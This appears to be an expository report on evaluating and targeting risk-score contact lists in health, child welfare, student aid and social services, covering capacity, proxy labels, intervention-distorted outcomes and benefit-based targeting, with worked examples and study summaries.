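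Staff cannot always serve people in order of their risk scores. An online booking page may not show the scores, and some public services must treat all requests equally.

The response rates in the sepsis simulation are weaker evidence, because Chan and colleagues got the figures of 10% and 60% from a clinician at the hospital system rather than by measuring them. Moderate errors in these figures do limited damage. If only 40% of the people contacted in the small example asked for the service, the best list would be the top third. A team that expected 60% and contacted 30 people would serve a value of 12.65 instead of 13.3, a loss of 5%. A team can check uptake fairly easily by counting how many of the first few hundred people contacted take a place.

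Response rates also vary between people. If people at high risk are more likely to ask unprompted, crowding out does less harm and the list can be shorter. If mostly low-risk people come forward, the list should be longer, so that people at high risk get a larger share of the places. Chan and colleagues extend their proof to cases where contact works better on people with higher scores, but not to the opposite case. That case may be common in social services, because the people in most trouble can be the hardest to reach.

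A more basic objection is that the model assigns no penalty to contacting people or turning them away. Going from 20 people to 30 in the small example raises the value served by 0.2 of a case, but it takes ten more contacts and brings in five people who don't get a place. Any team that gives real weight to wasted calls or disappointed callers would stop at 20. The argument for a longer list is much stronger with 10 places, where the gain is 2.1 cases.

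No hospital has tried the recommended thresholds on its wards as part of this work. The simulation counts a sepsis patient as a success if the assistant checks them in time, even if their doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan study of late alerts showed that there can be many such patients.

### What staff do with a score

In the sepsis simulation, an alert raises the chance of a check by the same amount whatever the score. Child-welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, responded to scores quite differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams had to decide whether to investigate each of 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect.

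The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. The workers reviewed and discussed the family's history and the new report before looking at the score.

When the score agreed with their decision, the workers noted this and moved on. They found mid-range scores of little use. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away by saying the model relied too much on the past or lacked context. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

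Only two decisions changed because of a high score, a 16 and a 20. A regression found no significant link between scores and decisions, with a coefficient of −0.02 in log-odds per point and a standard error of 0.04. But it does not rule out a large effect, because the 95% interval runs up to about 0.06 per point. At that value, a child scored 20 would have about three times the odds of being investigated as a child scored 1. The transcripts are better evidence because they record the workers' reasons.

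Some of those reasons were good. The model did not use the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score. But ignoring mid-range scores discarded information. The screen showed the predicted removal rate for each score, and a team could have agreed in advance on the rate that justified an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team do this. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

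If staff elsewhere act only on the highest scores, they will contact fewer people than the list contains. In the example of 10,000 people, a threshold of 20% lists 1,000 people, including 320 cases. If staff acted on only the top 500, they would reach 200 of those cases, and recall calculated from the whole list would be 60% too high.

Risk scores can change decisions about the people at highest risk. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The few scores that changed the Colorado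 workers' decisions were also at the top of the scale, but the Northampton supervisors responded often enough to affect what happened to families.

These decisions could be much better. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with 4,681 families in which teams could consult a similar score, most children confirmed as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. But staff may not use the recommendations they get. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool's suggestion of the best employment programme for each jobseeker and largely ignored it.

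### Alert overload

Long lists can also wear down the people who work through them. In the sepsis simulation, flagging the top 40% of patients produces 80 alerts per shift, and at the assumed response rates the assistant would need to check about 60 patients. An assistant with time for 20 would miss two-thirds of them. The best threshold for Epic's model would produce 16 alerts, and the assistant would need to make about 28 checks.

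The simulation assumes a 60% response rate however many alerts staff receive. Staff who get too many are likely to respond to a smaller share, so a long list would probably do worse than the simulation predicts. Suppose that, in the small example, contacting 40 people instead of 30 cut the response rate from 60% to 40%. The value served would be 13.3 instead of 14.0, and the team would do better to contact 20.

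There is little evidence on how quickly staff attention declines. Liu and colleagues warn that fatigue from the alerts of Epic's first sepsis model could undermine any benefit. The Michigan hospital's decision to pause those alerts shows that the load had become intolerable, but not how many true warnings nurses had already stopped acting on. A team can measure the decline among its own staff by recording the share of alerts they act on each week and comparing busy weeks with quiet ones.

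### Better prediction or more places

An organisation with money to spend can buy a better model or pay for more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a prediction-access ratio:

gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

More places are the better purchase as long as their cost, relative to the cost of better prediction, is below this ratio.

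Perdomo calculates the ratio for two standard statistical models. If the benefit of the service is a quantity, such as extra years of life, and follows a normal distribution, the ratio is γ ÷ α, where α is the share of people the service can take and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the predictions explain. With places for 5% of people and predictions that explain 20% of the variation, γ is 0.45 and the ratio is about 9. If the benefit is yes-or-no, such as finding a job, a different formula gives about 38 for the same figures. When places are this scarce, better prediction is worth buying first only if it is very cheap.

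In the example of 10,000 people, calling the second 500 would add 120 cases. To find 120 more cases without making more calls, a new model would have to raise precision in the top 500 from 40% to 64%.

Perdomo limits the result to services that help most of the people who get them, such as tutoring or vaccination. If a service harms many people, as an invasive test can, prediction is also useful for ruling people out. The formulas assume that predictions estimate each person's benefit, but most contact teams have only a risk score.

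*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the same ratio to a goal closer to that of a contact list, reaching as many of the people in greatest need as possible. It concludes that better prediction matters most when there is no model yet, because even a crude one is a large improvement on choosing at random, and when the system is already almost perfect. For most real systems, which fall between these two cases, a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal increase in the share of variation the model explains.

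One study used records of 274,515 German jobseekers and a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. An agency using the model to choose whom to screen would reach 28% of these long-term cases if it could screen 10% of jobseekers, and 56% if it could screen 25%. To reach three-quarters of them, it would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share who were long-term unemployed. A much simpler decision tree that fits on one printed page reached only 1–8% fewer long-term cases. An agency could therefore use the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers.

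Their measure treats false alarms as harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of job support but not for a visit from child protection. The answer also depends on how a programme measures success. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) used survey data on 4,694 households to simulate cash transfers in Ethiopia. A $100 transfer cost about eight times as much as the $13 survey needed to estimate a household's poverty. If success meant the number of poor households reached, a typical programme that had surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% already had the right balance and should expand both together. If a dollar counted for more when it went to a poorer household, the same programme should have spent more on surveys and less on transfers. In their German data, most of the gain from prediction came from one type of information, a jobseeker's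 past dealings with the employment agency.

A program can also spend part of its budget on checking whether people are in need before giving them a place. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) examines how to split a budget between such checks and the service itself. It assumes that the predictions are already as good as the data allow and that a check settles whether a person is in need. This approach suits a means-tested benefit, but it is less useful to a team trying to prevent missed appointments, because no check made beforehand can reveal whether a patient would turn up without being contacted.

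Prediction looks much more valuable when the alternative is to visit everyone in an area. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compares two ways of sending canvassers to tell tenants in and around St. Louis about help with avoiding eviction. One policy sends them to every rental property in the neighbourhoods with the highest number of recent evictions. The other sends them only to the properties a model rates as high risk, about 8.5% of the total. Each policy gets the same budget, and travelling between neighbourhoods uses more of it than going next door.

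In a simulation on past court records, with a budget large enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, targeted visits prevented an expected 67 evictions and untargeted visits 12. The simulation assumes that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%, which nobody has shown. But the same assumption applies to both policies, so a weaker effect would shrink both numbers, and targeted visits would still prevent more than five times as many evictions.

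High-risk homes were widely scattered, and most properties in even the worst neighbourhoods were at low risk. Mashiat and colleagues had expected targeting to matter less in such a segregated area because high-risk homes might cluster together. Using an earlier theoretical model, other researchers had found that targeting individuals was worthwhile only when inequality was low and budgets were high. That model did not account for travel, and it assumed that an untargeted programme could already avoid the best-off people, which door-to-door canvassers cannot do.

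The St. Louis result fits the pattern in the German data because it compares using a model with having no individual predictions, the situation in which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues expect the largest gains. It doesn't show that a better eviction model would be worth buying. It also doesn't carry over to every service. In Wisconsin's schools, individual predictions added little to what the state already knew about each school. Even in St. Louis, targeting lost its clear advantage in one case, in the county, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods cost 50 times as much as a visit next door, and canvassers had to visit the highest-risk properties first regardless of location.

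## When the recorded outcome misleads: stand-in measures and past contacts

Precision, calibration and net benefit all compare scores with recorded outcomes, which can mislead however many people the records cover. An organisation may have recorded something that only resembles the outcome it cares about. Contacting people may have prevented the outcome, or staff may have looked for it only among the people they contacted.

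### A model that predicted cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial risk models to choose patients. Such models score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used model at a large academic hospital. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th. The researchers linked scores from 2013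 to 2015 to bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

The model was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26.3% more active chronic conditions (4.8 against 3.8). Their diabetes was also more severe, by an amount that corresponds to about a 30% difference in mortality.

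Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that insurance does not remove, such as transport, childcare and distrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

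The researchers simulated a list without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for, using only patients kept out of training. Avoidable cost is the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

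| Label | Share of all cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that tested these models only against total cost would choose the one trained on total cost. It would miss that the model trained on chronic conditions captures 41% more illness and almost as much avoidable cost, and nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected.

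Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The model's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. On the day the study appeared, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, telling it to show that its Impact Pro model was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary by the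 study's funder, reports that the researchers offered other developers free help.

Researchers still use the case to test methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to examine how the choice of risk factors, as well as the label, affects which patients a model identifies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that detected the biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. A hospital could run such a check before settling on a label.

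Other contact models predict stand-in measures too. A jail booking depends on where the police are as well as on what people do. The child-welfare score in Douglas County predicts removal from home, a decision by officials that only indirectly measures harm to the child. An evaluator can look for a second measure that is closer to the real goal and compare it across groups for people with the same score.

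### Contacts that prevent the recorded case

Even a perfect label becomes misleading once contact works. Suppose the team in the example calls the top 500, of whom 200 would have had the outcome, and the calls prevent a quarter of those cases. The records will show 150 cases, and the model will seem to have a precision of 30%:

| | No calls | Calls prevent a quarter of cases | Calls prevent three-quarters of cases |
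|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases, top 500 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Recorded cases, everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 850 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Apparent recall | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| Apparent lift | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Apparent ROC area | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The scores and the list are the same in every column. The better the calls work, the worse the model looks.

A model retrained on these records will reproduce the error, predicting a 30% risk for people like the top 500. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, cite QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with high scores, so a model refitted to those patients' later records would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

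Retraining can also change the order of the list. If calls prevented half of the cases, the top 500 would have a recorded risk of 20%, below the 24% of the next 500, whom nobody called. The retrained model would put the next 500 first. A team that can call only 500 people would switch its calls to them and prevent 60 cases instead of 100. The people it dropped would then have a recorded risk of 40%, and retraining again would put them back on top.

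Repeated retraining may settle on a wrong answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, in a system that gives treatment in proportion to the score. A score of 30% prompts a milder treatment that leaves the person's risk at 30%, so the score can settle there and look accurate.

### Recovering the risk without contact

A contact team needs the model to predict each person's risk if the team does not contact them and every other service carries on as usual. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the records of people whose care the score has guided are not enough to determine this risk, because different untreated risks can produce the same records.

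The most reliable labels come from people whom the team randomly chooses not to contact. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes setting aside some people for whom nobody calculates a score. Patients whom staff scored and then decided not to treat are no substitute for a randomly chosen group, because staff had reasons for leaving them out.

The ethical problem is that some people who would have benefited get no contact. If the team in the example picks 50 of its top 500 at random and doesn't call them, about 20 of the 50 will have the outcome, and calls would have prevented five of those cases. But the team can call 50 people further down the list instead, where the risk is 24%. If calls prevent the same share of cases there, they prevent three, so the net result is two more cases.

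The group is small, and a rate measured on 50 people is as uncertain as precision measured on a list of 50. Pooling eight rounds, with new people each time, would narrow the 95% interval around a true risk of 40% to about 35% to 45%. When the team retrains the model, it should count each person set aside ten times, because each represents ten people on the list.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe how to choose the size of the group when the team calculates no score for its members. If n of N people are in the group,

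total cost = n × (cost per person without a score) + (N − n) × (cost per person with a score trained on n people)

Setting aside a larger group leaves more people without a score but makes the score better for everyone else, so the best size is somewhere between no one and everyone. Under their assumptions, a population eight times as large has only about four times the total cost. If the organisation never updates the model, or retrains it on contacted people, the cost rises at least in proportion to the population. They therefore argue that refusing to set anyone aside can be the less ethical choice, since everyone then gets a worse score. Their argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. It is easier to accept for tooth decay than for their main example, pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

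Data from people who were contacted can also help an evaluator. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial in which the University of Michigan's hospital randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients got a check-in call. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's model predicted readmission better than the index it already used. The researchers estimated performance among the called patients in two ways. For the first, they estimated each person's risk without a call and used it to reweight the called patients so that they resembled people who weren't called. For the second, they took the called patients' actual outcomes and removed the estimated effect of the calls. They averaged the two estimates and combined the result with the estimate from the control group.

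To have an 80% chance of detecting the Epic model's advantage, a trial needed more than 1,000 patients when the test used only the control group, and 200 when it used the weighted method. The smaller trial size depends on good estimates of risk and of the effect of calls. These are hard to get from 200 people, so Chen and colleagues advise checking them first. Simply averaging the results for called and uncalled patients is riskier. In a test on antibiotic resistance data, it ranked models less accurately than using the control group alone.

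If nobody randomised the contacts, analysts can try to model who received them. The usual method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to uncontacted people who resemble those whom staff usually contacted. If staff contacted 80% of people with a certain record, each of the remaining 20% counts five times. This method doesn't require staff to withhold contact from anyone, but it fails when they contact everyone above a cut-off, because that group then has no uncontacted people to weight.

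It also fails when staff acted on information that they never recorded. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of housing for homeless people. A caseworker may learn in conversation that someone has no friends or family to turn to, and house that person first. The people left unhoused are then safer than their records suggest, so the new score ranks people in the caseworker's most urgent category too low. Edmonds and colleagues let the weights vary within a range, set by how much hidden information might have mattered, and choose the score that does best in the worst case. In tests on partly artificial data, this cut calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with standard methods, but somebody still has to guess how strong the hidden information was.

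Checking such a model is difficult too. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) relied mainly on tests that assumed its own estimates of the treatment's effect were correct, because the alternative required assumptions that its data did not support.

Data from before the model's launch were not influenced by it, and using them deprives nobody of contact. But they go out of date, as Zurich's records of appointment reasons did, and they may reflect earlier contacts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that some women in the data behind their pre-eclampsia score may already have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them.

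### Cases that nobody looked for

Some outcomes get recorded only if somebody checks. Courts learn whether a defendant would miss a trial date only if they release the defendant, as *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) explains for pretrial risk scores. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the outcome in the example is neglect at home, which staff can confirm only by visiting. They visit the top 500 and find 200 cases. Staff learn of a quarter of the 800 cases among everyone else in some other way. The records contain 400 cases, so recall appears to be 50% when it is 20%. Precision is still correct, but lift appears to be 10 instead of 4.

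The missing cases also bias the comparison towards the model already in use. Suppose the old model's list has 200 recorded cases and a new model's top 500 includes 260 cases. Of those 260, 100 are also on the old list and have been recorded, but only 40 of the other 160 have been. An evaluator would count 140 cases for the new model and 200 for the old one, and reject the better model.

Random checks outside the list can correct this. If staff visited 300 unlisted people at random, they would expect to find about 25 cases. That implies roughly 800 cases among all 9,500 unlisted people, with an interval from about 500 to 1,100, which puts recall between 15% and 29%. But 300 visits would use more than half of the team's capacity, and a visit about neglect is a serious intrusion on a family nobody has raised a concern about.

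Analysts can sometimes use differences between staff instead, because a team that investigates more reports finds outcomes that a team investigating fewer would miss. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that such methods still supply no true outcome for patients whose recovery nobody could observe. The paper studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe, and uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to the others. These judgements stand in for the missing outcomes, but they may share the errors of the doctors who made the original decisions.

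### Self-fulfilling predictions

Effective contact makes a good model look bad. When staff instead use a score to withhold help, a model can look good even though its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

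Suppose 500 patients have fast-growing tumours and 500 have slow-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 200 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 300 of the others are alive after six months. Without treatment, only 100 of those with fast-growing tumours live that long. If the hospital adopts the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 100 more patients die within six months. The model's ROC area rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so researchers validating it after the launch would conclude that it had improved.

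The meaning of a change in the ROC area therefore depends on what staff did before and whom they now treat:

| Before the model | With the model | ROC area rises | ROC area falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | People at high risk treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | People at high risk treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | People with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
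| Everyone treated | People with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |

A new contact list usually belongs in the top row. In the example, the ROC area falls from 0.69 to 0.67 because the calls work. If the area rose, the calls might be making the outcome more likely, for instance because pupils who learn they are on a dropout list become discouraged.

The table assumes that one yes-or-no characteristic determines the score, that staff used to treat everyone alike, and that the mix of people has not changed. Real models are more complicated, so a change in the ROC area is at most a clue. But the problem can arise under ordinary conditions. In simulations where treatment helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose ROC area rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

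They also prove, in the same simple setting, that a model which is calibrated both before and after launch has been useless for decisions. Either staff treat people as they did before, or the changes make no difference to anyone's outcome. If calls prevent a quarter of cases, people scored 40% have the outcome 30% of the time, so the model is miscalibrated because the calls work. Outside this setting, a calibrated model might still be useful. For example, if the untreated risk of the top 500 rose from 40% to 53%, calls that prevented a quarter of cases would bring it back to about 40%, and the scores would look correct.

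### Monitoring and retraining after launch

Routine monitoring usually tracks accuracy, and van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that guidance from American and European medical regulators does the same. A fall in accuracy can mean that the model is out of date or that the contacts are working. A team that leaves some listed people uncontacted at random can tell which. If the model gives the top 500 a score of 40%, the possible results include:

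| Outcome rate, contacted | Outcome rate, left uncontacted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | The scores are right and contact prevents a quarter of cases |
| 30% | 30% | The scores are too high and contact does little |
| 40% | 53% | Risk has risen, and successful contact hides the change |
| 50% | 40% | Contact causes cases or uncovers ones that would have gone unrecorded |

The team needs several hundred people in the uncontacted group to separate these explanations from chance. It should also log every contact, including unanswered calls, and keep each person's score at the time.

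Without such a group, a team can track outcomes and staff decisions before and after launch, but other changes in the same period can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomizes which staff can see the scores.

A threshold that changes over time also provides evidence, because patients before and after the change can be compared. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk, who gets treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. However, earlier patients' outcomes influence the later model and threshold, so the two groups are not independent. The paper proposes a statistical design that accounts for this dependence.

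*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a similar problem for a company that approves changes to an AI product from offline tests, without a live experiment. The company stops collecting live results for the changes it approves, so it may not notice if good test results no longer lead to good results for customers. The paper recommends sending a random fraction of approved changes to a live experiment anyway. A contact team can get the same protection by setting aside a few listed people in every round and checking a few unlisted ones.

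This is still necessary where regulators have rules on updates. When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote, the European Union required a new approval for each update of a medical risk model, while the United States was moving towards letting developers update a model without seeking approval each time. They warn that the American approach could let bias from retraining go undetected. A developer could meet a requirement to monitor accuracy and still retrain on records that the model's success had distorted.

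## Highest risk or greatest benefit: whom a contact helps

Precision, recall and calibration all measure how well a model predicts what would happen if nobody contacted anyone. Staff contact people to change what happens, so they also need to know how much difference a contact makes, and to whom. The people at highest risk of a bad outcome are not always those a phone call is most likely to help.

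### One person, two possible outcomes

Everyone on a list has two possible outcomes, one if staff make contact and one if they don't. Some people will have the bad outcome in both cases, and some in neither. Contact prevents the bad outcome for others and may cause it for a few. Staff see only one of the two outcomes, so they can't tell which kind of person they have contacted.

The effect of contact is the difference between a person's chance of the outcome with contact and without it. Nobody can observe it for one person, so analysts estimate an average for people with similar records. This is easy if staff chose at random whom to call. Suppose that among people with a certain score, 24% of those left alone had the outcome and 16% of those called did. The average effect is then a reduction of 8 percentage points. Even with a perfect trial, analysts could not determine whether 100 calls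 prevent eight cases and cause none, or prevent 12 and cause four.

Estimating effects from ordinary records instead of a trial can fail for the same reasons as estimating untreated risk from them. Staff may have contacted everyone of a certain kind, or chosen whom to contact based on things they never recorded. Liu and colleagues add that, even in a trial, contacting one person must not change anyone else's outcome. This condition fails when a service has few places and the people contacted take places that others would have had.

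### Two patterns of benefit in the worked example

Suppose that calling all 10,000 people in the example would prevent 250 of the 1,000 cases. That total fits many patterns of benefit, including these two:

| Place in the ranking | True risk | Effect of a call, pattern A | Effect of a call, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 40% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Next 500 | 24% | 6 points | 8 points |
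| Next 1,000 | 15% | 3.75 points | 6 points |
| Next 3,000 | 9% | 2.25 points | 3 points |
| Last 5,000 | 5.2% | 1.3 points | 1 point |

In pattern A, a call removes a quarter of each person's risk, so the people at highest risk gain most. There is some reason to expect this pattern in medicine. In *Beyond Differences*, Fuchs and Kreiss (2026) cite a comparison of clinical trials in which the event rate among untreated patients predicted a treatment's absolute effect but not its relative effect.

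In pattern B, a call does little for the people at highest risk. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from outreach to American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A comatose patient on a ventilator has a very high risk of further costly care, but an outreach worker can't help them yet. A patient who has just started insulin may be at lower risk but gain much more from outreach.

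If the team calls people in order of risk, the two patterns give these results:

| People called | Precision | Cases prevented, A | Cases prevented, B | Prevented per 100 calls, A | Prevented per 100 calls, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 50 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32% | 80 | 50 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 23.5% | 117.5 | 110 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 14.8% | 185 | 200 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 250 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

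Precision and net benefit are the same in both patterns, because precision depends only on risk without contact and net benefit gives every true case the same value. But a team with 500 places prevents five times as many cases in pattern A as in pattern B. In pattern B, the team would prevent more cases by choosing 500 people at random (12.5 on average), and more still by calling the second 500 (40).

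Benefit per contact falls steadily in pattern A as the list grows. In pattern B it rises until the list reaches 2,000 people and then falls. The length of the list therefore affects how well the service appears to work. Under pattern B, a pilot with the top 500 people would find an effect of 2 points, and the organisation might abandon a service that could prevent 110 cases with 2,000 calls. Under pattern A, the same pilot would find an effect of 10 points. A manager who expected that effect to continue would predict that 2,000 calls would prevent 200 cases, but they would prevent 117.5.

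### Reminders about student aid

American students must reapply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two randomised trials that the behavioural-design organisation ideas42 ran with the City University of New York. The trials covered community college students who had not reapplied by February. The control group got the colleges' usual emails. Other students also got emails and text messages telling them, for example, that many people finish the form in half an hour, or where on campus to find help.

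In 2017 the trial had 25,167 students at three colleges, and half of them got the reminders. By the 30 June deadline, 37% of students without reminders and 43% of those with them had filed, an effect of 6.4 percentage points. In 2018 the trial had 40,638 students at five colleges, and 38% filed without reminders and 50% with them, an effect of 12.1 points. The standard errors were 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the reminders almost certainly worked.

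Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only half of them. They estimated the reminder's effect on each student with a causal forest of 3,000 decision trees. Each tree splits the students into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible. The forest estimates the effect on a student by comparing reminded and unreminded students who often fall into the same group as that student. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 15 points in 2017, and there was no sign that reminders discouraged anyone.

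To test a rule for choosing students, the researchers divided the 2017 students into ten parts. They fitted the model on nine parts, used it to rank the students in the tenth, and repeated this until they had ranked everyone. The trial had assigned reminders at random, so the half of the students that the rule chose included both reminded and unreminded students. The researchers estimated what the rule would have achieved by comparing these two groups' filing rates, and did not run a new trial of the rules.

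| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effect according to a simpler combined model | About 75% |

Without reminders, 36.5% of students would have filed on time. The usual practice is to contact the people at highest risk, but reminding the half of students least likely to file would have raised this only to about 38.5%, while reminding a random half would have raised it to about 40%. Reminding the students chosen by the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%.

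The combined model first predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is fairly easy to do. It then adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing to represent the effect of a reminder, so only that one number has to be estimated from the trial. A more flexible version that also used the causal forest's estimates did no better. The 95% intervals for the causal forest (60% to 77%) and the combined model (67% to 84%) overlap, so the difference between them is less certain than the failure of ranking by risk.

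### Why the middle gained most

A reminder makes filing slightly easier or more appealing. It changes what a student does only if the student was already close to filing. If a reminder multiplied every student's odds of filing by 1.35, the gains would be:

| Chance of filing without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 25.2% | 5.2 points |
| 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 points |
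| 80% | 84.4% | 4.4 points |
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2 points |

The best policy in the 2017 data was to start with students who had a middling chance of filing and remind those with the lowest chance last. Many students in the last group had probably left college. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders began gained much less than the others. Splitting students by whether they were still enrolled separated larger effects from smaller ones about as well as splitting them into two groups by the causal forest's estimates.

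Reminding the students most likely to file also worked fairly well, and it beat the causal forest when the list was long. A likely explanation is that only 36.5% of students would have filed without a reminder, so many in the likelier half probably had a roughly even chance of filing.

The same reasoning gives a different answer when the outcome is rare. In the example of 10,000 people, nobody's risk is above 40%, so the people at highest risk are the ones closest to 50%. A call that cut everyone's odds of the outcome by 30% would lower risk by 8.2 points in the top 500, 5.9 points in the next 500, and 1.5 points in the last 5,000. That is close to pattern A. Pattern B needs another cause, such as people at the top having problems too serious for a call to solve, as the Johnson County researchers suspected. A team should therefore not assume that its middle band will gain most just because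 New York's did.

Reminders are also cheap and did no apparent harm, so the university had little reason to leave anyone out. The choice of whom to contact matters far more for a service that takes hours of staff time per person.

### Other evidence on high risk and high benefit

Companies face the same problem when they try to keep customers. They commonly predict who is about to cancel and send those customers an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in two field experiments. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit, and a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their response to the offer instead of their risk lowered the cancellation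 rate by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, an offer to the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, points out that these comparisons came from simulations on the experiments' data. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two live field experiments, in which campaigns that ranked customers by the expected gain in profit from an offer earned significantly more than campaigns based on competing models.

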